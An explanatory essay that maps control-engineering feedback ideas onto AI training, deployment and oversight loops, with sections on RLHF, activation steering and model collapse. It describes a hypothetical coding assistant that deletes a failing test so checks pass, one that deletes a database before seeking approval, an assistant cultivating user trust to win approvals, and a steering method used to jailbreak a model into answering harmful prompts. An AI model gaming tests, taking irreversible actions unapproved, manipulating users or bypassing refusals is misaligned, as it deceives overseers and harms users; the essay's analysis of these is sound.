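# What "closed-loop" means in AI alignment: training loops, deployment loops and oversight loops

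## What a closed loop is in control engineering

In control engineering, a closed loop is a system whose output feeds back and affects what it does next. In an open loop, the system's actions do not depend on their results. Writers on AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have borrowed the phrase, and a single product can fit it in several ways at once. For example, the developer of a coding assistant built on a language model might collect ratings of its answers and train the next version on them. While the assistant works, it runs commands, and their output is added to the text it uses to choose its next step. A reviewer watches the assistant and can stop it.

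Each of these facts has gone by the name of a closed loop, or near enough. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, calls alignment a "closed-loop design problem" because the training data depend on the model that learns from them. For Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, the loop is the running agent's cycle of acting, taking in the result and revising. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model human oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system and intervene. The phrase covers different paths here, and they need separate names:

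- The **training loop** is the path by which a model's outputs, or judgments of them, become data that change the weights of that model or a successor.
- The **deployment loop** is the path by which a running system's actions change its later observations while its weights stay fixed.
- The **oversight loop** is the path by which an overseer's judgment of the system leads to a correction of it.

One click can be part of more than one loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that when a user approves an agent's action, the click may prevent a harm and authorise the action, and the developer may later train on it.

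Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They determine the model's policy, the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The context is the text a language model receives as input when it acts. According to *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent's context consists of standing instructions, the task, and a record of the tools the agent has run with their outputs. A failed command therefore changes the context but not the weights. A reward model is a separate model that developers train on people's comparisons of answers so that its scores can replace human ratings.

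### A boiler with a timer, and with a thermostat

A house with central heating has all the parts of a control loop. The process is what someone wants to control, here the warming of the house, and its output is the room temperature. The controller sets how hard the boiler works. If the controller is a timer, the boiler runs for the same hours at the same strength in freezing and mild weather. The room may end up too hot or too cold, but its temperature has no effect on the boiler, so this is an open loop.

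A thermostat provides that path. Its thermometer is the sensor, and the temperature set on the dial is the reference. The difference between the reference and the reading is the error, and the controller adjusts the boiler's heat output based on that error. On a cold night, the reading falls, the error grows, and the controller increases the boiler's output.

The textbook *Feedback Control of Dynamic Systems* calls control closed-loop if the controller uses a measurement of the output it controls, and open-loop if it does not. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a textbook chapter on feedback, defines a closed loop more loosely, as systems that influence one another in a cycle. This looser definition doesn't require anyone to have set a target for the loop to hold, so it covers a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker and a model whose outputs return as training data.

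### What feedback suppresses and what it passes on

How much good does the thermostat do? Suppose the boiler's heat rises in proportion to the error (many household thermostats only switch on and off, which makes the arithmetic messier), and count temperature in degrees above what the house would have with no heating. Let r be the reference and y the true temperature. The thermometer may be off by some amount b, so that it shows y + b. Let d be a disturbance, such as an open window, that would shift the temperature by d degrees if the boiler did not react. The loop gain, L, is the number of degrees of warming that the boiler supplies for each degree of measured error. Once everything has settled,

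y = L(r − y − b) + d

and collecting the terms in y gives

y = L(r − b)/(1 + L) + d/(1 + L).

If L = 9 and the dial is set to 10 degrees of warming, the room settles at 9 degrees when there is no disturbance and the thermometer is perfect. It stays one degree short because this kind of controller needs some error to keep the boiler running. If someone then opens a window, a disturbance that would cool a house on a timer by 1 degree, the room cools by only 0.1, to 8.9, because the larger error makes the boiler produce more heat.

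If the window is shut but the thermometer reads one degree too high, the room drops from 9 to 8.1 degrees. This 0.9-degree change is nine times as large as the one caused by the open window. With the timer, the sensor error would have no effect, because a timer doesn't use a thermometer.

| Loop gain L | Output shift from a disturbance of 1 | Output shift from a sensor error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1 | 0 |
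| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

Each row adds up to 1 if the minus sign is ignored. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call the two fractions the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), and the complementary sensitivity function, T = L/(1 + L). Since S + T = 1, no controller can make both small for the same kind of signal. Feedback suppresses disturbances in the process but passes on measurement errors, and a higher gain increases both effects.

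Many controllers add up the error over time and keep adjusting their output until none is left, which engineers call integral action. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives a short proof that if such a loop settles, it settles with zero error. But this is the measured error, so if the thermometer reads one degree high, the room settles one degree too cold while the instruments show no error.

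Feedback greatly reduces the effect of problems in the process itself. If the boiler ages and delivers a tenth less heat, the loop gain falls from 9 to 8.1, but the room only falls from 9 degrees to about 8.9. With the same boiler on a timer, the room would fall to 8.1. Åström lists the ability to "make good systems from bad components" among the good properties of feedback. Closed loops have a reputation for robustness because they cope with disturbances and changes in the process, but they do not correct the sensor's errors.

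Engineers can tolerate the trade-off mostly because it applies separately at each frequency. Disturbances tend to be slow (weather) and measurement noise tends to be fast (a flickering reading), so a designer can give the loop a high gain for slow changes and a low one for fast changes. Dahleh and colleagues remark that one rarely needs both fractions small in the same range. A constant sensor bias is the exception, because it is a measurement error that doesn't change over time. *Control Theory Tutorial*, Steven Frank's book on Austria-Forum, gives an example in which the loop rejects fast sensor noise and is little affected by changes in the process, but a slow bias in the measurement feeds back and makes the output wrong.

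In the training loop, a reward model or another automatic judge serves as the thermometer. Song reports that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, which resembles a thermometer that reads high more than one whose readings fluctuate randomly. Averaging more scores from the same judge would remove random fluctuations but not the preference for length. The formula describes linear systems that have settled, so it does not apply to a language model in training, which is neither linear nor settled. The training loop still acts on the measured value, as other closed loops do, because that is the only value fed back to it.

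Feedback has another drawback. Åström shows that for many systems, reducing sensitivity at one frequency increases it at another, which control engineers call the water-bed effect. He also gives an example of a system whose output smoothly follows a change in the reference, so anyone who tested only that response would approve the design, but a steady disturbance makes the output grow without limit. He advises looking at all the responses before judging a loop, and says that showing only a few is a common omission in papers and books.

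### Feedback that shrinks a deviation and feedback that enlarges it

The thermostat works by negative feedback, which shrinks deviations, whereas positive feedback enlarges them. Suppose a system is 1 unit away from where it should be, and each trip around the loop multiplies that deviation by 0.8. After ten trips, about 0.11 is left. If each trip multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the deviation is 2.6 after ten trips and 6.7 after twenty. Both loops are closed, and they are not easy to tell apart after a single trip, when the deviation is 0.8 in one and 1.1 in the other.

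A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats more as the room gets warmer, still has the parts of a closed loop, including a thermometer, a dial and a path back to the boiler. Its diagram would differ from a normal thermostat's by only one minus sign. This reversal creates positive feedback, which can move a system to a new equilibrium or to instability, according to Wang and colleagues. The miswired boiler would stop increasing its output once it reached its maximum.

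A correction in the right direction can still destabilize the system if it is too large. If the controller corrects each deviation by 2.2 times its size, each new deviation is −1.2 times the last, so the system overshoots the target by more each time.

Open-loop control is sometimes sensible. Wang and colleagues write that in an open loop "perturbations accumulate without bound unless the plant is intrinsically stable", where the plant is the process being controlled. A house is stable in this sense because it loses heat faster as it gets warmer, so running the heating on a timer causes only modest errors. A stick balanced on a fingertip is unstable and falls without feedback.

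### When a closed loop corrects anything

Negative feedback pulls the measured output toward the reference. This counts as correction only if the sensor measures the quantity that matters, the reference is right, the feedback has the right sign, and the controller can influence the process strongly and quickly enough.

A coding model that revises its own work can form a loop without a sensor. In an experiment in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), a model rewrote its program for ten rounds, each time starting from its previous version, with no access to the hidden tests of boundary cases. The loop was closed in the sense that the output came back as input. On both tasks, the program settled into a stable version that ran but was wrong. The experimenters then tried several kinds of feedback from that point. On one of the tasks, feedback about the specific error improved the repairs,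 while generic feedback and feedback that did not match the problem did not. Generic feedback could change the code substantially without improving its score on the hidden tests. The study was small, with five runs per task, and the experimenters had screened for cases in which the model got stuck and had checked whether targeted feedback was informative. It shows that a loop can keep running without correcting errors, but not how often that happens.

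A sensor may also become unreliable when conditions move outside its range. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets later, can cause the same problem in AI. Song notes that it affects the evaluator as well as the model, because the evaluator's scores can become misleading if the answers differ substantially from those developers used to calibrate it.

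A wrong reference, or target value, is harder to notice from inside the loop. If someone sets the thermostat to 12 degrees when the family wants 20, it will hold the house at 12 despite wind and open windows, and a better loop will hold it there more steadily. The error reads zero because the loop measures it against the 12-degree setting, not the temperature the family wants.

Authority is the power to move the process far enough. A small boiler already at full output in a hard frost cannot add more heat, however accurate the thermometer. Åström's list of fundamental limits includes the size and rate of the output from an actuator, the part that acts on the process. In his disk drive example, the motor can take at most half an ampere, which caps the arm's acceleration at 500 metres per second squared whatever the controller computes. The kind of action matters too. A thermostat connected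 only to a boiler cannot cool a house in a heatwave. Wang and colleagues trace this to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a regulator with fewer distinguishable states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. For Gaube and colleagues, a human overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is needed and must have the control or causal influence to carry it out. A reviewer who spots a bad command but has no stop button meets only the first requirement.

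How fast a loop needs to be depends on how fast things go wrong. Åström calculates this for a stick balanced upright, where a shorter stick falls faster. With a human reaction lag of 0.07 seconds, the stick has to be longer than about half a metre for robust balancing. A camera system with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance a four-centimetre stick. Late corrections may also push in the wrong direction and make the loop unstable. Some actions cannot be corrected afterwards. A coding assistant that deletes a database and then asks its reviewer for approval has only informed the reviewer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this kind of exchange notification rather than control.

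## What writers on AI mean by "closed loop"

Song uses the phrase "closed-loop design problem" about alignment data, and divides the making of that data into three stages: gathering candidate answers, judging them, and turning the judgments into a training signal such as a score or a ranked pair. If the model in training writes the candidates, each update changes the answers the judge sees in the next round. If the model has learned to answer a question in nearly the same way every time, even a good judge has nothing to compare, and training runs short of informative examples.

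Song complains that many developers work as if in an open loop, treating the preference data and the judge as static, and recommends sampling fresh answers and recalibrating the judge as the model changes. But the same survey covers offline methods, which use a fixed set of answers, often from a stronger model. The student model's output can't change that set, so the path through the data is open. The slogan works better as advice on building a pipeline than as a description of every pipeline. Song's narrower statement that the pipeline "operates as a closed loop" in iterative or online settings is more accurate.

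### Closing the loop with human feedback

Two surveys of control theory and deep learning place the loop in the updating of weights. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well with a reward model. The language model is the plant, the reward model supplies the feedback signal, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. According to the survey, this "effectively closes the loop between model generation and human intent".

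In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) assign the parts a little differently. They treat the model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. They also describe human preferences as a "closed-loop supervisory signal".

In the pipeline that Nosrati and colleagues describe, developers fit a reward model to human feedback, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. People may have finished rating by then, and if so, their dislike of an answer that the reward model scores highly can't affect the training. The feedback in this loop comes from an earlier estimate of what people prefer. Developers can add a slower loop around this fast one by collecting ratings of the current model's answers and refitting the reward model.

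Nosrati and colleagues also credit RLHF with "error correction", but the analogy with a thermostat is loose here. A thermostat's error is zero at the set temperature, whereas in RLHF a higher score is always better, so the error never reaches zero. Song's version of the objective includes a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from a "reference policy". This policy limits drift, while a control engineer's reference is the value the loop should reach.

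### What counts as a step

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also write that training a neural network "becomes an open-loop control design problem". They measure time differently here than in their account of RLHF, which is why the two descriptions seem to conflict.

They start from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives from the layer before. If there are very many layers and each correction is small, one can treat depth in the network as time and write

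dz/dt = Σ(W(t) z(t)).

Here z(t) stands for the numbers at depth t, W(t) for the weights at that depth, and Σ for a fixed function that the network applies to each number. To a control engineer, W(t) looks like a control input that steers z from the question to the answer. Training has to find one schedule of weights that steers every example to its own target. After training, the schedule runs the same way whatever happens to z, much as a heating timer runs the same way whatever the room's temperature. To close this loop, W would have to depend on z(t) as well as on t.

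In RLHF, by contrast, one step is one update of the weights. The full pass through the layers happens within that step, and the feedback is the score of a finished answer.

The article also describes a loop in how a language model writes. The model predicts a token (a word or part of one), the program appends it to the input, and the model processes the longer text, "analogously to a feedback loop". The weights stay fixed while the context grows, which makes this about the smallest possible deployment loop. It has no sensor for the outside world, so a wrong word returns to the input with nothing to mark it as wrong.

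For researchers on self-driving cars, "closed loop" usually means a loop that runs through the car's surroundings. In a closed-loop test, the car's steering and braking change the scene it meets next. Activation steering means changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input, without changing its weights. In work on this technique, "closed loop" refers to a correction that stays inside the model.

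Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, take each layer as a step in time. They compare average activations on two sets of prompts, one that represents the behaviour they want to move away from and one that represents the behaviour they want to reach. If e(k) is the difference between these averages at layer k, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes a correction roughly of the form

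u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(1) + … + e(k)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k − 1)].

The first term works like the proportional thermostat in the boiler example, and the sum is integral action. The last term reduces overshoot by reacting to how fast the difference changes. The constants K set how strongly each term acts.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that several popular steering methods use only the proportional term and so leave a steady error. They tested this on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, measuring how much of the initial error remained at each layer. With proportional control alone, the error fell and then levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

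This is feedback control, but the error is an average over prompts that the experimenters prepared in advance. When the program later adds the stored correction on a new prompt, nothing measures the error on that prompt. This step is therefore closer to open-loop control, even though the controller computed the correction in a closed loop.

Whoever runs the method also chooses the target. One of the tasks in the paper is jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. For this task, the method steers the model's activations on harmful prompts toward its activations on harmless ones, so that it answers the harmful requests. A better controller makes the model comply with those requests more reliably.

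### "Closed" as sealed, and "closed" as fixed

Other uses of "closed" have little to do with feedback. In thermodynamics, a closed system exchanges no matter with its surroundings. People use the word in a similar sense when they call training closed because a model learns only from text that models have written. If developers repeat this over many generations without fresh human data, the models can lose the variety of the original data, which is known as model collapse.

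Having a feedback loop and being sealed off from outside input are separate properties. A thermostat runs a closed loop, but cold air still enters the house and people can change the setting. A coding assistant that learns from its users' ratings also has a loop that takes in outside information. If a developer instead trains a model once on a fixed set of text from an unrelated model, the training is sealed off from human writing but has no loop, because none of the new model's outputs return to its training.

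A loop can also be partly sealed. Song describes self-rewarding language models, in which the same model writes the answers and scores them, so the judgment comes from inside the loop even if people supply the questions. Song also reports evidence that language models acting as judges favour answers from their own model family, an "echo chamber" effect, and describes a proposed remedy of using judges from other families. This brings in a different judgment but leaves the feedback loop closed.

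*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses "closed" to mean fixed. A specification here is any formal statement of the values a system should follow, such as a reward function or a list of written principles. It closes at "the moment a specification ceases to update from the process it governs". In control engineering terms, a closed specification lacks a feedback path, so Spizzirri's "closed" means nearly what engineers call "open-loop".

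Writers apply both labels to RLHF. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues credit it with closing the loop, while Spizzirri lists it among the methods that rely on closed specifications. Both can be right about the same training run, because the weights change in response to the reward model's scores while the reward model stays fixed. In the house example, the boiler responds to the thermometer, but the dial is stuck at one setting.

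Spizzirri gives three reasons to worry about the glued dial:

- Records of what people chose do not settle what they ought to choose. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a moral conviction or may have misread the question, and the data look the same.
- Values such as liberty and mercy may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. If so, no single score can rank every outcome correctly.
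- A widely used system changes the world to which its specification applies, and the words in the specification can change meaning as a result. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem.

Consent is one of Spizzirri's examples of the frame problem. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to get a user's approval before it takes any consequential action. Over time the user comes to trust the assistant and approves actions they would once have refused. A rule that counts approvals will not detect a problem, even if training rewarded the assistant for cultivating that trust.

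Spizzirri's main claim is that the usual repairs undermine one another. For example, a developer might respect plural values by keeping several objectives instead of one score, but the frame problem implies that those objectives will change meaning while the system operates. Spizzirri claims to have shown only that the known repairs fail, not that every conceivable one does.

This is a fair argument against a specification that never changes, but a weaker one for any particular way of changing it. If the developer revised the consent rule based on users' later approvals, the assistant's influence on those approvals would also shape the rule. The specification would then be open in Spizzirri's sense and could drift along with the behaviour it is supposed to govern. Spizzirri acknowledges part of this problem, noting that new preference data come in the old vocabulary, so retraining on them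 does not repair a change of meaning. The paper calls it "an empirical question" whether a specification can stay open and still do its job.

Spizzirri also accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that someone monitors from outside. The monitor supplies some of the feedback that the specification lacks. Timescale also affects how closed a specification is. If a company rewrites its principles with every release, its specification is fixed for months but open over several years.

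### An earlier taxonomy

The closest earlier attempt to separate these loops is *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a paper on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The paper distinguishes three kinds of feedback and uses household heating to explain them.

An ordinary thermostat uses **control feedback**, reacting many times per second under fixed rules. **Behavioural feedback** changes the rules. For example, a smart thermostat might review how well it has kept the room steady and start the furnace earlier in future. **Exogenous feedback** occurs when the system's wider environment changes in response to it. If smart thermostats spread, people may come to expect a different level of comfort, and a whole region's electrical load may change. Another example is a video app whose recommendations encourage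 creators to make more attention-grabbing videos, including ones that exploit outrage and conspiracy.

A second paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), applies the taxonomy to chatbots. Control feedback corresponds to the deployment loop, because the chatbot reacts to the conversation while its weights stay fixed. Strictly, the paper's definition of control feedback covers only the step from the text so far to the next word, which is half of that loop. The user's reply, which changes the text the chatbot sees next, belongs to what the paper calls the dynamics of the environment.

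Behavioural feedback matches the training loop less closely. It includes updating a model's weights with data from its use, but also improving the chatbot through "better prompt engineering". A developer who reads bad answers and rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions changes its behaviour without training it. Under the definitions used here, that is an oversight loop, because someone's judgment led to a correction.

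Exogenous feedback is mostly a slow effect of deployment. The system acts, its surroundings adapt, and the system later operates in the changed surroundings. This can take so long that the developer has already replaced the weights, and the changed surroundings then also supply the data for the next version. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish exogenous feedback from ordinary distribution shift because the system itself helps cause the shift. They think designers could in principle have the system plan for these effects, given rich enough observations and a long enough horizon, but doubt that this is possible in practice.

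The taxonomy has no separate arrow for oversight. Oversight appears in the Reward Report, a document the authors want developers to keep. The report lists oversight metrics, which matter to an overseer but are not part of the reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. It also lists events that should trigger a review, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to make one. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

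The example report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, includes questions about which outputs would compel the designers to take it offline and who can veto its operation. These entries contain most of what an oversight loop needs, including something to measure, a threshold and a way to intervene. But the report can't correct the chatbot by itself, so if a trigger leads only to another changelog entry, the chatbot stays the same.

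The BlenderBot example also shows that labels alone are a poor guide to whether a loop exists. The authors classify the chatbot's size, 175 billion parameters, as control feedback, its interface for users' complaints as behavioural feedback, and the designers' plan to share data with other researchers as a constructive kind of exogenous feedback. A larger model may react to a conversation more skilfully, but its size does not feed anything back to it. The taxonomy works well enough for sorting design choices, but tracing the feedback path helps to establish whether there is a loop and which one it is.

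### Four questions that identify a loop

To trace a closed loop, it is enough to ask what is fed back, what that feedback changes, what it is compared with, and how long a round trip takes.

These questions quickly settle most of the cases above. In RLHF, an answer's score returns and changes the weights, and the standard is whatever the reward model learned from people's earlier choices. When a language model writes a sentence, its own words return and change the context, with no built-in comparison with a standard. In activation steering, a difference between averages returns and changes the activations in later layers, within a single pass through the model. This fits none of the three loops, and it doesn't need to. Spizzirri's closed specification fails the first question because nothing returns to the specification.

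The table gives the answers for the training, deployment and oversight loops. The times are rough and vary a great deal between systems.

| Question | Training loop | Deployment loop | Oversight loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What returns? | The model's outputs, or scores and comparisons of them | Tool results, users' replies, changes in the surroundings, the model's own earlier text | An overseer's judgment of an action, a log or a test result |
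| What does it change? | The weights of the model or a successor | What the system observes next, and through that its next action | Whatever the overseer can reach: a pending action, a permission, the instructions, the weights, or whether the system runs at all |
| What is it compared with? | A reward model's standard, people's preferences or a test; nothing, if the outputs simply return as text to imitate | The task or goal, if the system checks its results against it; otherwise nothing | A rule, a threshold or the overseer's own idea of acceptable behaviour |
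| How long does it take? | Seconds or minutes for an update within a training run; days to months if the data come from a released version | Less than a second for a token, seconds to hours for a tool; years for some exogenous effects | Seconds for an approval; weeks or months for an audit |

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug it caught. The remaining tests pass, and that result enters the context within seconds, so the assistant carries on as if it had solved the problem. If the developer trains the next version on sessions that ended with passing tests, deleting tests may become more common some months later. A reviewer who reads the change that afternoon can restore the test and stop the assistant from editing test files. But if the reviewer looks only at the test results, none of the three loops will correct the deletion.

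## The training loop, in which outputs become training data

A developer asks a coding model for many solutions to a set of problems, keeps the ones a scorer accepts, and trains the model on them. The retrained model writes somewhat different solutions, and the developer can repeat the process. The scorer might be a test suite, a reward model or a person, and the developer might mix the accepted solutions with other data before training.

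Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, write the selection step as a formula (this is a different Song from the author of the alignment survey). Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model gives answer c to prompt x, and r(x, c) the probability that the scorer accepts it. The accepted answers then have the distribution

q(c | x) = p(c | x) r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of the model's answers to x that the scorer accepts. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, q becomes the p of the next turn.

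A slight preference in the scorer compounds with each turn of the loop. Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of long answers and 80% of equally good short ones, and the model starts with half of each. After one turn, 53% of the answers are long, rising to 76% after 10 turns and 99% after 40. Each turn multiplies the ratio of long to short answers by 1.125, so this is positive feedback. Real training copies the accepted answers less exactly, and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy slows the drift.

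### The loop within one training run

Reinforcement learning repeats this loop many times in a single run. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods in Song's survey, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the scorer scores each one. Training then raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the update favours the answer that scored 1. The updated model then writes the next group of answers. Online preference training is similar, but it compares newly generated answers with each other instead of averaging their scores.

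On-policy data consists of answers generated by the model being trained. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, which may include many that the model would never give. Suppose a small coding model often fails to close files, but the stronger model that wrote the training set always closes them. The training set then has no examples of the mistake, so no score penalizes it. With on-policy data, the mistake appears in the model's own answers and the scorer can penalize it, along with any new mistakes that the last update introduced. DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into, uses the same idea.

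Song describes methods that correct for offline data with less work. They weight each stored answer by how likely the current model is to give it, relative to the model that wrote it. If the current model would give an answer with probability 0.001 and the original model with probability 0.1, the answer gets a weight of 0.01. This stops unlikely answers from dominating the update, but it can't supply examples of mistakes that are missing from the data.

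On-policy data has its own drawbacks. Song lists the computation needed to generate answers throughout training, and instability when many of them are poor. On-policy data also limits what the model can discover, because if every answer to a hard problem scores 0, each score equals the group's average and the update has no direction. A correct solution from a stronger model would provide a direction, which is a good reason to keep some offline data.

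On-policy data also doesn't correct a faulty scorer. If a test suite misses a certain bug, answers with that bug pass, and training makes them more common. Sampling new answers from the model may make this worse, because the scorer can misjudge those too, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the misjudgments it started with.

The current model generates the answers, but the developer still chooses the prompts, so any situation the prompts leave out stays absent from training. A model trained only on short, single-file problems gets no practice at large projects or at long tasks, where errors can build up in the context.

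### The loop across generations

In a slower loop, one model's outputs become training data for its successors. A developer may do this deliberately, by training the next version on synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by a model. It also happens when people publish model outputs on the web and developers later collect them. The developer knows which answers the model wrote within a training run, but often nobody knows which content on the web came from a model. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) treats reliable detection of generated content as an open problem.

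The simplest example of model collapse uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. It then fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. Next, it draws 100 numbers from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, and fits again.

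The fitted mean lies in the middle of its own sample, so the numbers are a little closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. The fitted variance therefore comes out slightly too small. For n samples from a curve with variance σ²,

E[fitted variance] = (n − 1)/n × σ².

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

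The other 63% of the variance has become variation between runs in where the curve is centered. Each fit also gets the mean slightly wrong, and nothing corrects the error because the next sample comes from the fitted curve. Across many separate runs, the variance of the fitted means grows by exactly as much as the average variance within a curve shrinks. The runs therefore end with narrow curves in different places.

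| Generation | Average variance across runs | Variance in a typical (median) run | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

A typical run has less variance than the average across runs because the variance changes by multiplication. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. A few runs whose variance happens to stay high keep the average up while the variance of most runs shrinks.

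This is also why correcting the 1% bias doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) divides by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation. The paper proves that the variance still tends to zero, and its plot of 25 runs with 100 samples each shows this in every run.

The same paper shows that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, so collapse takes a very long time with a million samples per generation. It also shows that a word occurring λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations of resampling. After 100 generations, this lower bound is more than 99.99% for a word that occurs 1,000 times, but only about 10% for one that occurs 10 times. A word whose count reaches zero can't come back, so the rare parts of a language disappear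 first.

### Whether old or fresh data prevent collapse

The bell-curve example uses what researchers call the "replace" design, which discards all earlier data at each generation. The "accumulate" design keeps the original data and every later batch. Much of the dispute about model collapse arises because studies use different designs and different definitions of collapse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) calls collapse "inevitable" when models train exclusively on synthetic data. That is right for the bell curve if every generation has the same number of samples, but it's less clear if the number grows. If the first generation draws 100 numbers and each later one draws twice as many as the last, the expected variance falls by only about 2% in total. If each generation instead draws 100 more than the last, the expected variance approaches zero, but about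 95% of it is left after 100 generations.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that developers don't delete their earlier data, so results for "replace" are weak evidence about the models people build. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any rise in error, error that grows without bound, vanishing variance, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The group that ran it called this collapse, while another group took the same plot as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

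Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the paper on the second side of that argument. It compares the two designs in linear models. The squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but stays below a fairly small constant if data accumulate. In the position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues still treat the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

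For the bell-curve example, Turgeman and Tirer prove that if the original 100 numbers stay in the pool, the expected variance never drops below 98% of the true value, even if every later number is synthetic. The small error in the first sample remains, however, because no later batch contains any information that could correct it.

Fresh real data can correct it. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples, and the fit treats them alike because nobody can tell them apart. Let α_t be the synthetic fraction of batch t, n_t its size, and N_(t+1) the size of the pool once the batch is in it. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

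Σ (1 − α_t) n_t / N_(t+1) = ∞.

Each term is the share of the pool made up of newly arrived real data. Any fixed fraction of real data is enough, even 1%. The fraction can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly. With batches of equal size, 1/ln(t + 2) shrinks slowly enough, but 1/√t shrinks too fast.

Convergence can be so slow that the guarantee is of little practical use. When the synthetic share of each batch, α, is below half, the mean's squared error falls about as fast as with real data alone. Above half, it falls as N^(−2(1 − α)), where N is the amount of data. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. Turgeman and Tirer therefore see a case for detecting synthetic samples. In their calculations for pools of a million samples that were 90 to 95% synthetic, removing the synthetic ones helped about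 as much as having a thousand times more data.

Turgeman and Tirer also tried this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With any fixed share of real images in the training data, the generated images stayed better than at the start. With no real images, they never improved, but they did not get worse without limit. The one departure from the theory was that the improvement stopped after a while when most of the new images were synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be the reason.

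Other work on mixtures is less encouraging. For regression, where a model learns to predict a number, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. This need not contradict Turgeman and Tirer. Suppose 1% of all measurements come from an instrument that reads one degree too high. The average is then 0.01 degrees too high, however many measurements there are. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, the source of the synthetic data improves because each round refits it on a pool containing more real data. The training procedure matters too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that error also stops falling when a linear model trains on all the data together, but that a two-stage procedure avoids this.

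Large models can fail in more ways than a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance to estimate, and they can fail sooner. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, consider variance loss too slow to matter much in practice. They retrained diffusion models on their own images, starting from as many as 32,768 real photographs, and measured how far each generated image was from the nearest image in the training set. That distance fell almost exponentially, and after several generations the models mostly copied their training images. The generated images bunched into many tight clusters, but their overall spread stayed fairly stable, so a check on variance could easily have missed the problem. Shi and colleagues report the same change when they kept the old images and trained on a sample from the growing pool, which suggests that keeping old data is a weaker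 remedy than the linear models imply.

For language models, the largest of these experiments covers only one generation. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbooks that a model had written from scratch. Training on rephrased pages showed no sign of collapse. At the larger data sizes, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error on held-out text 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on textbooks gave notably worse results. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than web text alone, but one with one-third did better once there was enough data.

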